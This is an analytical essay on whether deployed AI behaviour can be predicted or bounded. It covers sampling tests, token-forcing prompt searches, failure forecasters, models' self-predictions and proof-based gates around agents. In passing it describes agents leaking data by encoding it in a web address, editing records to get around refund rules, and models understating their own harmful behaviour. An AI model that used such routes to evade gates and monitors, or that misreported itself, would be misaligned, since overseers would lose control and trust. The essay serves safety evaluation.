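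Detecting rarer outputs increases the required sample far more than using finer classes does. Raising N from 10 to 100 increases the sample from 104 to 149, while keeping N at 10 and lowering p from 0.05 to 0.001 increases it to 5,296. Cheng and colleagues miscalculate the sample in an example about toxicity scores, with eight classes, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. They recommend 2,204 conversations, a figure that comes from dividing a base-10 logarithm by a natural one, but the formula gives 5,073. With only 2,204, the upper bound on the risk of missing a class is 88 per cent instead of 5 per cent.

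### From one opening to many

Cheng and colleagues count a class as controllable if at least a share 1 − α of openings can reach it. To estimate which classes qualify, they draw k openings at random, estimate the reachable set of each, and keep only the classes that appear in all k sets. They set α to 0.1 and k to 61. If the individual estimates are right, a class that fewer than 90 per cent of openings can reach has less than a 0.16 per cent chance (0.9^61) of being kept.

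All 61 estimates have to be right. If each had a 5 per cent risk of error, the chance that all were right would be about 4 per cent. Each estimate therefore needs a much smaller δ, which raises the number of conversations per opening from 104 to 204 for formality. The whole test takes 61 × 204 = 12,444 conversations.

This procedure rarely accepts a class that it should reject, but it often rejects one that it should accept. A class that can be reached from 95 per cent of openings meets the definition, yet it has only a 4 per cent chance of appearing in all 61 sets. Even at 99 per cent, the chance is 54 per cent. Cheng and colleagues state in a footnote that their estimate has no false negatives, but their own example contradicts this. It has four openings and four string lengths, and each length can be reached from exactly three of the openings. With α = 0.25, all four lengths are controllable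 by definition, but a sample that included all four openings would exclude all of them from the estimate. A low score therefore shows that the test failed to find a class from at least one opening, but not that this would happen with more than one opening in ten.

### Results on simple tasks

The language experiments cover three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and four easily understood tasks. Another model wrote the conversation openings, which were unrelated to the tasks. Each conversation ran for up to five turns. If an answer missed the target, the model received an automatic message describing the error, for example that the answer was too formal and by how much.

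The table gives the share of the target range that Cheng and colleagues estimated to be controllable after five turns, when the first request included five worked examples. The first number in each cell is for a model that always picks the most probable next word, and the second is for one that picks words by chance.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a given formality (0 to 1) | 0.57 / 0.68 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
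| String of 1 to 10 characters | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| Sentence with a given average word length (2 to 10) | 0.18 / 0.51 | 0.07 / 0.09 | 0.61 / 0.64 |
| Even or odd number | 0.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 1.00 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile, and the differences between tasks support this. Qwen3-4B covers the full range of formality but only 7 per cent of the range of word lengths, where it tended to produce stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. Nobody could have predicted one score from the other. The wording of the request also matters. Without the worked examples, none of the three models covered the full range of formality within five turns.

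In the last row, SmolLM3-3B scores zero although it usually gave the kind of number requested. The test ran only two conversations per opening, apparently one for each possible request, so a single wrong answer could remove a class from the estimate. When the model's words were chosen at random, its score rose to 1.00, although Cheng and colleagues report that random choice made the models follow requests less faithfully. The score could rise while control got worse because an even number counts as reached even if the user asked for an odd one.

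A tester therefore also has to measure how closely the output follows the request, which Cheng and colleagues call calibration. In their tests of image generators, all of which started from a blank opening, FLUX-s and SDXL produced images at every level of colour saturation, but the correlation between the level requested and the level produced was below 0.1, so a user had almost no way of choosing the level. When asked to draw between 0 and 20 copies of an object, FLUX-s had a correlation above 0.9 but was still typically off by 3.5 objects. The generators did worse when asked to put an object in a particular part of the picture, and mostly put it in the centre.

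The conversations also show that an accurate error signal is of limited use if the system doesn't respond to it in a regular way. The automatic messages gave the models the exact size and direction of each error. In one successful case, a request for 25.65 per cent formality first produced a sentence at 12.27 per cent and then, after one correction, another at 25.24. But when asked for 96.31 per cent, Qwen3-4B started at 99.72 and in the remaining turns produced near-identical sentences telling someone to proceed to a designated location, all scoring about 99.6. Many other conversations overshot the target. Examples helped Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B more than five rounds of correction did, while correction helped SmolLM3-3B more than examples did.

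Across five versions of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable share of the formality range rose with model size. Calibration improved less. Without examples, the largest version still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for a score chosen at random. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly* points out that Cheng and colleagues tested no frontier models. Much larger systems may well handle all four language tasks, so the scores are weak evidence about them. The results do show that success on one task is a poor guide to success on another, so operators have reason to test each quantity they mean to control.

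### What a determined user can reach

Safety testers are often most interested in classes of output that nobody should be able to reach. Cheng and colleagues suggest dividing outputs into two classes, safe and unsafe. With N = 2, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.001, the bound requires 3,688 conversations. If none produces an unsafe output, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that prompts drawn from the chosen distribution have a probability below 0.001 of producing one from that opening, provided the readout recognises unsafe outputs. Cheng and colleagues call a class unreachable if it does not appear in a large enough sample, but "improbable under the sampled prompts" would be more accurate.

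The difference matters because a determined user searches for prompts instead of drawing them at random. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) tested such a search on passages from Wikipedia. The researchers chose a target for the next token (a word or part of a word) and used an optimisation algorithm to look for a short prompt that would make the target the model's most likely continuation. With prompts of at most ten tokens, they succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time when the target was one of the 75 tokens that were initially most likely. Prompts of four tokens were enough for some of the tokens that were initially least likely.

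A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10^18 four-token prompts. If only one of them works, 3,688 random draws will almost certainly miss it, but an algorithm that uses the model's internal gradients to improve its guesses may find it. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that a low initial likelihood "cannot guarantee exclusion from the reachable set". Their experiments used models from 2023 and forced only single tokens, which is much easier than getting a full set of dangerous instructions. But their conclusion applies to any test that relies on how often an output appears.

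A search that finds a working prompt proves that an output is reachable, but a failed search proves little. Proving that an output is unreachable requires a limit that holds for all inputs. Bhargava and colleagues derive such a limit from the parameters of a single attention head, one of the many components through which a language model combines information from different words, but they have no comparable result for a whole model. A tester who expects attacks can at least sample from known attack prompts. The bound then applies to that distribution, but not to attacks invented later.

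### What survives an update

The guarantee also applies only to one frozen model, with one distribution of inputs and openings and one readout. *GenCtrl* has no result about retraining the model, but a short addition to its argument gives one.

Let P(j) be the probability that the old model's output falls in class j, and Q(j) the same probability for the retrained model, with the openings and inputs unchanged. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of outcomes. If it is at most Δ, no single class can have gained more than Δ. So if Q(j) ≥ p + Δ, then

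P(j) ≥ Q(j) − Δ ≥ p

and the old sample already covered class j, with the original confidence of 1 − δ. After the update, the old test still covers every class whose new probability is at least p + Δ. It guarantees nothing about rarer ones.

This loss is mild for common outputs. With p = 0.05 and Δ = 0.02, for example, the threshold rises to 0.07. The loss is severe for rare outputs. If p = 0.001 and Δ = 0.01, the threshold rises to 0.011, so an unsafe output could occur in 1 per cent of conversations after the update without the old test having had a fair chance of finding it. A tester can allow for an update by sampling more conversations beforehand. To cover outputs of probability 0.001 after a change of Δ = 0.0005, the original test must use p = 0.0005, which takes about twice as many conversations as p = 0.001. If Δ is 0.001 or more, no number of conversations is enough to cover those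 outputs.

An update can also entirely remove a class of outputs to which the old model gave a probability of Δ or less. An operator who relies on a correction to produce a safe answer therefore needs to know how often it worked, not just that it worked once.

Small changes can add up, because the total distance is at most the sum of the separate ones. Ten updates with Δ = 0.005 each can raise the threshold from 0.05 to 0.10. The same reasoning applies when the users change. If the distribution of inputs shifts by a total variation distance of η, the outputs of an unchanged model shift by at most η, and the threshold becomes p + Δ + η. When the share of unusual requests goes from 5 to 30 per cent and nothing else about the requests changes, η is 0.25. A test designed to cover outputs of probability 0.05 then covers only those of probability 0.30 or more, even if the model is unchanged.

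All of this is useful only to someone who knows Δ. Measuring Δ after an update means sampling the new model, in which case one might as well repeat the test. Bounding it in advance requires predicting what the training will do. Repeating the test is practical for a model that changes every few months, if the developer tells the operator about each change. It is much less practical for an assistant that adds to its memory after every job, because the assistant in use may no longer match the frozen copy being tested by the end of 12,444 conversations.

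## The case for forecasting AI behaviour statistically

Advocates of statistical forecasting want to measure how often a trained AI system fails, and in what circumstances, without needing a theory of how it works. Insurers price motor insurance in a similar way. They can't say what any one driver will do, but they know which drivers, roads and times of day are associated with more claims, and they revise their rates as new claims come in. The controllability test of Cheng and colleagues also requires no knowledge of a model's mechanism, but it shows only which outputs can occur. Forecasters want to know how likely a system is to succeed at a particular task before anyone gives it that task.

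### Equal averages, unequal predictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out the programme, defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate "key validity indicators", meaning measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. The definition does not require them to anticipate the outputs themselves. For example, someone who asks a language model for a marketing speech needs to know in advance whether it will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and sell the product, but may want wording that nobody could have foreseen.

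The paper's main illustration is a set of six imaginary systems, A to F, that drive cars and have the same average success rate, 62.5 per cent. A's success depends on how winding the road is and B's on how thick the fog is, so a simple formula with one variable predicts each of them well. Predicting C and D requires both variables. The failures of E and F follow a more complicated pattern, if any.

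In a simplified case, the roads fall into eight equally common classes, and A succeeds on every journey in the five straightest classes and fails on every journey in the other three. Its owner can let a human drive on those three, after which A never fails. If F fails at random on three journeys in eight, whatever the route, its owner has no such rule for avoiding the failures.

Predictability can outweigh a large difference in skill. If each success has a value of 1, each failure a value of −c, and each journey left to a human a value of 0, then a system that succeeds on 90 per cent of journeys and fails at random is worth 0.9 − 0.1c per journey. A is worth 0.625 per journey with its rule, so it is the better choice when a failure is more than 2.75 times as bad as a success is good.

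*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers should put predictability before performance. Engineers have no complete specification against which to verify a general-purpose system, and its average success rate doesn't show whether it will handle the next request correctly. Human oversight also depends on prediction, since a supervisor who doesn't know where failures are likely can only check everything or check at random. The paper also connects prediction with legal liability, which often depends on whether a harm was foreseeable. It proposes judging this by whether any available and diligent method could have predicted the harm. Under that standard, a firm that ignored a good forecaster could not defend itself by saying it hadn't foreseen the harm.

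A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so predictability is useful only if the system also succeeds some of the time. The paper accepts that developers must trade predictability against success. The driving example also makes forecasting look easy, because everyone knows that bends and fog make driving harder. For a request to summarise a contract or repair a program, someone first has to find out which features make the task harder.

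### Scales of demand and ability

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose a general set of such features in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics, each rating one kind of demand that a question makes, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover the question's length and how unusual it is. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might rate 4 on understanding other minds and 0 on quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ratings.

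Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, we can predict that the model will fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. For their actual forecasts, they trained a statistical classifier for each model, which estimates the probability of success from the question's 18 demands and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess.

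They measured these forecasts by AUROC, the probability that the forecaster gave a higher chance of success to a random question the model answered correctly than to a random question it got wrong. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and guessing would score 0.5. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| What the forecaster uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
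|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the question's demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The question's text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| An average of numerical codes for the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

In the last column, the researchers withheld entire benchmarks (published collections of test questions) while training the forecaster. An operator who moves a model to a new kind of work is in a similar position. In the bottom row, the forecaster based on word codes scored 0.85 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks but 0.40 on new benchmarks, which is worse than guessing. An operator who relied on it would have trusted GPT-4o more on the questions it got wrong than on those it got right. The forecaster based on demands still scored 0.83 for the same model on new benchmarks.

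An operator could use these forecasts to send the riskiest tasks to a human, accepting that a fifth of the tasks the model would have done correctly would be sent too. If the forecaster's scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, the operator would catch about 71 per cent of the failures with an AUROC of 0.84, and about 55 per cent with an AUROC of 0.75. This is useful for dividing work between a model and its supervisors, but nearly half of the failures on new benchmarks would still be missed.

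Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the decline to their data. Their 63 tasks leave many combinations of demands uncovered, and few questions were too hard for the best models. The figure for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The researchers expect better coverage to close the gap, which is plausible but untested, and coverage is hardest to get for the newest uses. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and the questions had answers that could be marked right or wrong. The rubrics do not yet rate anything like how strongly a task encourages a model to deceive a user, although the researchers invite others to add scales for safety.

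The scales are useful for systems that change because they rate the questions, so the ratings stay valid when a developer replaces the model. Only the model's abilities need to be measured again, and fitting the classifier afterwards took four seconds on a laptop processor.

### Forecasters trained on one frozen model

Other researchers have trained forecasters on the behaviour of a single frozen model. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out long passages of working before they answer. This working often omits what determined the answer, such as a hint in the question, even though it looks like an explanation. Levy and colleagues therefore treated it as data in which a second model might find patterns, whether or not it is a true account.

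In one study, researchers ran the target model ten times on each question to estimate the probability that it would repeat a given answer. They also removed parts of the question one at a time and ran the model ten more times on each version to measure how much the answer depended on each part. They then trained a copy of the target model to estimate these quantities from the record of a single run. Once trained, the copy can make these estimates without further runs of the target.

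The main target was OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The questions came from mathematical word problems, factual claims based on Wikipedia and logic exercises. The forecaster was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two much larger models that read the same working as ordinary text. It also used less than one ten-thousandth of their estimated computing. It did worse without the working, or when its starting parameters were random instead of copied from the target.

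The forecaster succeeded where reading the explanation did not, which is good evidence that people can forecast a model's behaviour without explaining it. But the forecaster applies less widely than the demand scales. After learning from two sets of questions, it needed up to 600 steps of further training before it worked on a third. Starting from a copy of the target also requires the target's parameters, which an operator usually doesn't have. And a model that gives the same answer every time may still be wrong.

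*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) makes the forecast earlier, before the model produces the first word of its answer. The researchers recorded the activations in one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, while it read each prompt. They then had it answer each prompt four times and averaged the activations over each answer. Using 500,000 prompts from real conversations, they trained several forecasters to predict that average from the activations during reading. Two of the forecasters also predicted how much the average would vary between answers.

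An average activation means little to an operator, so He and Jiralerspong tested whether it carried information about behaviour. They trained simple classifiers to detect behaviours such as deception from the activations of real answers, then applied them to the predicted activations. For all four groups of behaviour they studied, one of the forecasters gave better results than predicting the behaviour directly from the prompt's activations, though some of the gains were small. Another model labelled the behaviours, and the researchers did not check its labels extensively against human judgement.

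Accuracy again declined on unfamiliar material. One forecaster ranked prompts by how much the answers would vary. The ranking's correlation with the true ranking was 0.83 on ordinary conversations but 0.61 on WeirdChat, a catalogue of prompts that produce unexpected AI behaviour. The forecaster also overestimated the variation on WeirdChat by a factor of nearly two. Safety testers care most about prompts like these. Even so, the method could flag a dangerous request before the model answers it, whereas sampling many answers can warn only after the behaviour has occurred.

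### Models' descriptions of themselves

Asking the model how it would behave would take less work. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on nine evaluations of behaviour and twelve model configurations from six developers. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, separately for each academic subject. They asked each model to predict its own rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with behaviour, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

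The average correlation between a model's predictions of its own behaviour and its actual behaviour was 0.04 when the model had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when it also saw the exact test questions. Asking it to predict "capable AI agents in general" from the same information gave 0.28, so asking about the model itself added nothing. Predictions based on the measured behaviour of the other models, without any questions to the model under test, gave 0.53. The larger, more recent models were no better at predicting themselves in particular.

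The answers were also biased. On average, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at 15 percentage points below a generic agent's. A regulator who relied on such answers would get a favourably slanted description of AI assistants in general. Blandfort and Pawar taught a model to predict some of its own behaviour by fine-tuning it, but the fine-tuning also changed the behaviour.

The figure of 0.53 is encouraging for forecasters because it means experience with one model often carries over to another, though it does so least where models differ most. On a test of whether agents violate a policy while carrying out a task, other models' behaviour had a correlation of −0.09 with the target's, and none of the fifteen methods in the study exceeded 0.24, partly because they were given only the opening of a long interaction. Operators increasingly use AI systems for long interactions,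 where the case for forecasting has the least evidence.

### What a test without failures proves

Forecasters of ordinary errors can learn from thousands of recorded failures. For the gravest errors there may be no recorded failures at all, and then the only evidence is the number of trials that went well. As in the sampling test of Cheng and colleagues, n independent trials that each fail with probability p all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

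(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n for any large n. A failure rate of 0.1 per cent means about 1,000 failures in a million uses. To bring the bound down to one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

Even the bound of 0.1 per cent depends on the trials being independent. If the 3,000 trials are really 30 requests, each reworded a hundred times, they may be worth little more than 30 independent trials, which would give a bound of 9.5 per cent. If the inspectors recognise only half of the failures, the bound doubles. The bound is also weaker if a developer tests several versions of a model and releases one that passes. If 20 versions each have a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one passes all 3,000 trials is about 64 per cent,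 although none is safer than the others.

Most importantly, actual use has to resemble the tests. If only 30 of the 3,000 test requests were of an unusual kind, a model that fails on 9.5 per cent of such requests would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing all 30. If unusual requests then made up 20 per cent of actual use, the model would fail on 1.9 per cent of all requests, even if it never failed on the rest. That is 19,000 failures per million requests, 19 times the original bound.

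Forecasters can partly remedy this by measuring failure rates separately for different kinds of request. In the earlier example of routine and unusual requests, an operator who knew both failure rates and the coming change in the mix could have calculated the new overall rate in advance. Demand scales extend this idea to many kinds of request at once. This works only if the failure rate for each kind of request stays the same. Those rates may change if the system responds differently when its input looks like a test, or if the new environment changes how causes and effects are connected.

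### The limit of behavioural evidence

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) of Google DeepMind work out mathematically how far an agent's behaviour in one environment determines its behaviour in another. Their assumptions favour the forecaster. The agent has an internal causal model of its world, a set of variables in which a rule determines each one from other variables and unobserved factors. It always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The model is also *grounded*, meaning that it gives the correct probabilities of what follows each decision in the environment where the observer has watched the agent. The observer knows all these probabilities, including those of the utility that each decision brings.

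Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In the data, 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half. Among the other 60 per cent, each treatment works for one patient in three. A hospital then uses the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure.

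Treatment 1 may not be the better choice, even though it looks like it. In the data, 60 per cent of patients never appeared with good blood pressure, and the drug may not make them respond like patients who already had it. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both fit the data perfectly. In one, treatment 1 would now work for 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. In the other, treatment 0 would work for 80 per cent and treatment 1 for 40 per cent. Two agents with these models would have identical records so far but would choose different treatments for the new patients.

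The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Let z be the condition that the change imposes on everyone, and let Y be 1 if a treatment works and 0 if it doesn't. Write P_d(z, Y = 1) for the share of all patients who are in condition z in the original data and for whom treatment d works. The data show how these patients respond. For patients outside condition z, the data are compatible with any success rate from 0 to 1 once the change has put them in it. So the lowest success rate that the agent's model can give to d is P_d(z, Y = 1), and the highest that it can give to a rival treatment e is P_e(z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_e(z). An observer can rule out e if the first exceeds the second, which simplifies to

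P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_e(z, Y = 0) > 1

This is the first theorem of Bellot and colleagues, applied to an agent that has no other information about the patient. If no pair of treatments meets the condition, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

For the medical system, with treatment 1 as d and treatment 0 as e, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The advantage of treatment 1 in the agent's model can therefore be as low as −0.4, and swapping the treatments in the calculation shows that it can be as high as 0.8. This range is narrower than the −1 to 1 possible without any data, but it includes both negative and positive values, so the observer still cannot predict which treatment the agent will choose.

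With the same success rates, the sum is 1.5 times the share of patients who already had good blood pressure, so the observer could rule out treatment 0 if that share were above two-thirds. Even if treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 never did, the share would have to be above one-half, assuming neither treatment affects blood pressure. In this setting, the observer can make a guaranteed prediction only if the new condition was already common in the old environment.

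The bounds can also be completely uninformative. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that something about its patients' blood pressure will be different at another hospital, but not what, the range returns to −1 to 1, regardless of what the data from the first hospital contain or how much there is. Information about the new patients can narrow the range again, although in their example both treatments remain possible.

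Relaxing the assumptions widens the range. If the agent's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the advantage of treatment 1 can be as low as −0.6 instead of −0.4. (Bellot and colleagues give −0.55, which they found by random sampling, but their formula allows −0.6.) The agent may also have learned to pursue a goal that only correlates with the intended one. If it counts at least 90 per cent of real successes as successes, the lower bound is −0.64. If nobody knows how the two goals are related, the bound is −1 again.

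Observers can narrow the range by watching the agent in more than one environment, especially environments where someone has deliberately changed the relevant condition. Knowing the causal structure also helps. If no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, patients whose blood pressure the drug has improved will respond like those who already had good blood pressure. Treatment 1 then has an expected success rate of 100 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for treatment 0, so the observer can predict the choice. Bellot and colleagues prove that a weaker assumption, which rules out hidden factors only among patients who are alike in some further respect, still gives a strictly tighter bound than the data alone. But the assumption must hold in the agent's internal model, which past behaviour cannot establish.

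No amount of observed behaviour can settle some questions about an agent's intentions. Under one definition, an agent is fair if, according to its own model, a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. If a group's members have an average utility of 0.7 under some decision, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change in that average from belonging to another group could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3 under the agent's model. Whatever the average, this range includes zero, so a regulator cannot prove from behaviour alone that the agent intends to be unfair in this sense. The range also always has a width of 1, so the regulator cannot prove that the agent is close to fair either.

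Forecasters can accept all of this and continue their work. The theorem covers every internal model that fits the data, however contrived, while forecasters assume that old patterns will mostly persist. The AUROC of 0.75 on new benchmarks shows that forecasts based on this assumption can succeed. A forecast that is usually right is enough for a bank deciding which loan applications to send to its staff, but not for anyone who needs to rule out a single catastrophic decision in conditions new to the system.

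The theorem also covers only behaviour. Two agents with identical records may differ in their activations, so a forecaster like He and Jiralerspong's might tell them apart. Their experiments did not test this, and only the developer could do so for models that are not open.

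## The case for proofs and built-in restrictions

An agent with a spotless record may still make one catastrophic decision in new conditions, and often no amount of past behaviour can rule this out. Advocates of proof and restriction therefore propose that a system should act only through a gate, a small component that stays fixed while the system learns. If someone has proved that the gate lets nothing unacceptable through, nobody needs to predict what the system will try to do. The proof still holds when the developer retrains the system, or when the system fills its memory and writes new tools.

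### A refund agent with a spending cap

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent handle refunds. The agent reads customers' messages and decides whom to pay, but it can pay them only by sending requests to a payment interface. The interface is an ordinary program, a few lines long, that pays requests of up to $500 and refuses larger ones.

This rule limits the size of each payment but not the number of payments. If the interface can handle one request per second, an agent that has learned something bizarre could pay out $43.2 million in a day. So the shop adds a daily budget of $20,000. The interface keeps a running total S, which starts each day at zero, and pays a request for an amount r only if

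0 < r ≤ 500 and S + r ≤ 20,000

S never exceeds 20,000, and the proof is easy. S starts at zero, a refusal leaves it unchanged, and a payment raises it to S + r only after the interface has checked that S + r is at most 20,000. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's parameters, memory or tools, so a total above $20,000 is outside the reachable set for every prompt and every version of the agent. Bhargava and colleagues had no such limit for a whole language model, but the shop has one for its whole system because the interface enforces it.

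The budget still allows a great deal of harm. An agent that sends 40 refunds of $500 a day to a fraudster stays within both limits and costs the shop $7.3 million in a year. The shop can add rules that each refund must match a paid order and not exceed its price, and that each order can be refunded only once. Money can then go only to people who bought something. But a customer may be owed a refund only if the goods arrived broken, and the interface can check only a record of that. An agent that can edit the records can make an order qualify for a refund. The rules also allow an agent to refuse every customer.

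A proof about the software also supports a claim about the world only under further assumptions. Proving that S never exceeds 20,000 in the program does not by itself show that the shop cannot lose more than $20,000 a day. If the agent can also write emails, it may promise a customer $2,000, which the shop then has to pay. If two copies of the interface both read S = 19,600 before either updates it, each can pay $400, and the shop pays out $20,400. If the programmer forgets to require that r be positive, the proof that S never exceeds 20,000 is still valid, but the agent might be able to charge customers by requesting refunds of minus $500.

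### Limits on effects instead of analysis of behaviour

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) argues that agents whose failures could be severe should be built on this principle. He distinguishes what a system can do from what its rules cover. Different teams usually define the two, so some abilities have no rule, and some rules concern abilities the system doesn't have. The more actions an agent takes, the more likely a monitor is to miss at least one. If a monitor misses 1 per cent of actions, the chance that it misses at least one of 100 actions is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. Checking the agent's programs in advance can't reliably catch every violation either, because by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour will comply with a given policy.

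McCann's remedy is to check only the program's effects and leave the program itself unanalysed. The agent's code can compute anything, but its language has no commands for acting on the world. The code can only describe a proposed action in a short piece of data, which a rule can always check.

McCann (2026) works out the design in *Intent-Driven Computing*. The agent produces an *intent*, which names an action, its target, its parameters and its context. An interpreter compares the intent with the policy and then allows it, denies it or passes it to a person. It records each decision in a log that reveals later tampering before any allowed action takes place. McCann proves that no effect can occur without a decision to allow it and that every request leaves a record. The proofs are short because only one rule of the language produces effects, and that rule requires permission.

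Making sure that real software matches the rules is harder. The guarantee depends on the virtual machine, the operating system and the hardware, none of which the proofs cover. Early testing also exposed a mismatch between the specification and the implementation that conventional tests could not detect. Later tests with more than 70,000 random inputs showed no mismatch. McCann is the sole author of both papers and works at Mashin, the company behind the implementation, so independent tests would strengthen the evidence considerably.

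McCann's case study is also a refund agent. In a simulation of 200 customer requests, the agent produced 847 intents. The interpreter allowed 423, denied 312 and passed 112 to a person. He then replayed the log with a refund limit of $1,000 instead of $500 and found that 89 of the denied intents would have gone through. An operator can use such a replay to estimate the effect of a rule change before making it. But the replay shows only how the interpreter would have treated the old requests. An agent that learns that larger refunds now go through may start asking for $900 where it used to ask for $450. The interpreter would still enforce the limit, but the operator's estimate may be wrong.

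McCann's design is weakest against combinations of permitted actions. He describes an agent that can query a database, browse the web and send emails, with a filter that checks only the emails. The agent retrieves confidential data, encodes it in a web address and leaks it by visiting the page. In McCann's design, the visit would have to pass the gate too, but a gate that checks only whether the agent has permission to browse would let it through. Stopping the leak requires a rule that connects the two actions, such as one that forbids browsing after the agent has read confidential data. That rule would also block harmless browsing, such as looking up a courier's delivery times after reading a customer's file.

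McCann acknowledges that a governed program can carry out a harmful plan if each step is authorised, and that his design will enforce a bad policy as faithfully as a good one. When he contrasts a small residual risk with "zero residual risk by construction", the zero applies only to the risk that an action skips the check, not to the risk that it passes the check and does harm.

### World model, specification and verifier

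A gate that judges actions by their consequences needs a way to predict those consequences. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a research programme for systems that can do this, which they call guaranteed-safe AI. It has three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces either a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

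Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. One of their examples is an AI system that screens DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them.

| Part | In the DNA example | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | How a molecule's structure relates to disease | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics |
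| Safety specification | Reject sequences that could help to make pathogens or toxins | The intuitions of a group of human judges | A formal statement of everything people want, in every context |
| Verifier | Show that a sequence's risk is below a set bound | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for a person to check |

In this scheme, a strong verifier must at least be able to calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked. Tests, including automated attacks, do not count as strong verification.

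Whether the learner can change without invalidating the guarantee depends on what the verifier checks. If it checks the model's parameters, fine-tuning invalidates the proof, just as it can invalidate a test. If it checks each output before the output takes effect, the guarantee still holds when the developer replaces the model. Dalrymple and colleagues allow both kinds of check, but they describe requiring the verifier to approve every output before it takes effect as a core feature of their approach.

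This approach doesn't require anyone to understand the model, which may be a great advantage. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing chess well. A verifier that only has to reject illegal moves works without information about how the player chooses them. The advantage is smaller outside chess, where nobody has a complete list of the rules.

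### Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme, whose first director was Dalrymple, began in mid-2024 and is due to end in 2027. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" of this kind. In April 2025, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) announced that nine British teams would develop methods for applying such guarantees in safety-critical settings.

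The programme has since changed course. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he stopped the part that would have trained specialised AI systems because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA also cancelled a second round of funding for applications that control physical systems. Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the programme also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

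The programme now concentrates on using AI to write software and hardware designs together with proofs that they are correct. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight cybersecurity projects, with £22 million in total, that range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA still presents its main demonstrations as a future goal, so the programme has not yet shown a general-purpose AI agent working with a guarantee about its effects on the world.

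The best evidence so far comes from ordinary software. Between 2012 and 2017, HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, built formally verified flight-control software, including some for a crewed helicopter. Expert attackers could not break it, according to Ammann's open letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (SoTA Letters). Their failure is stronger evidence than a proof alone, because they attacked real machines and could exploit anything the proof had left out. The letter also describes a team that used general-purpose AI to help rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in the proof language Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

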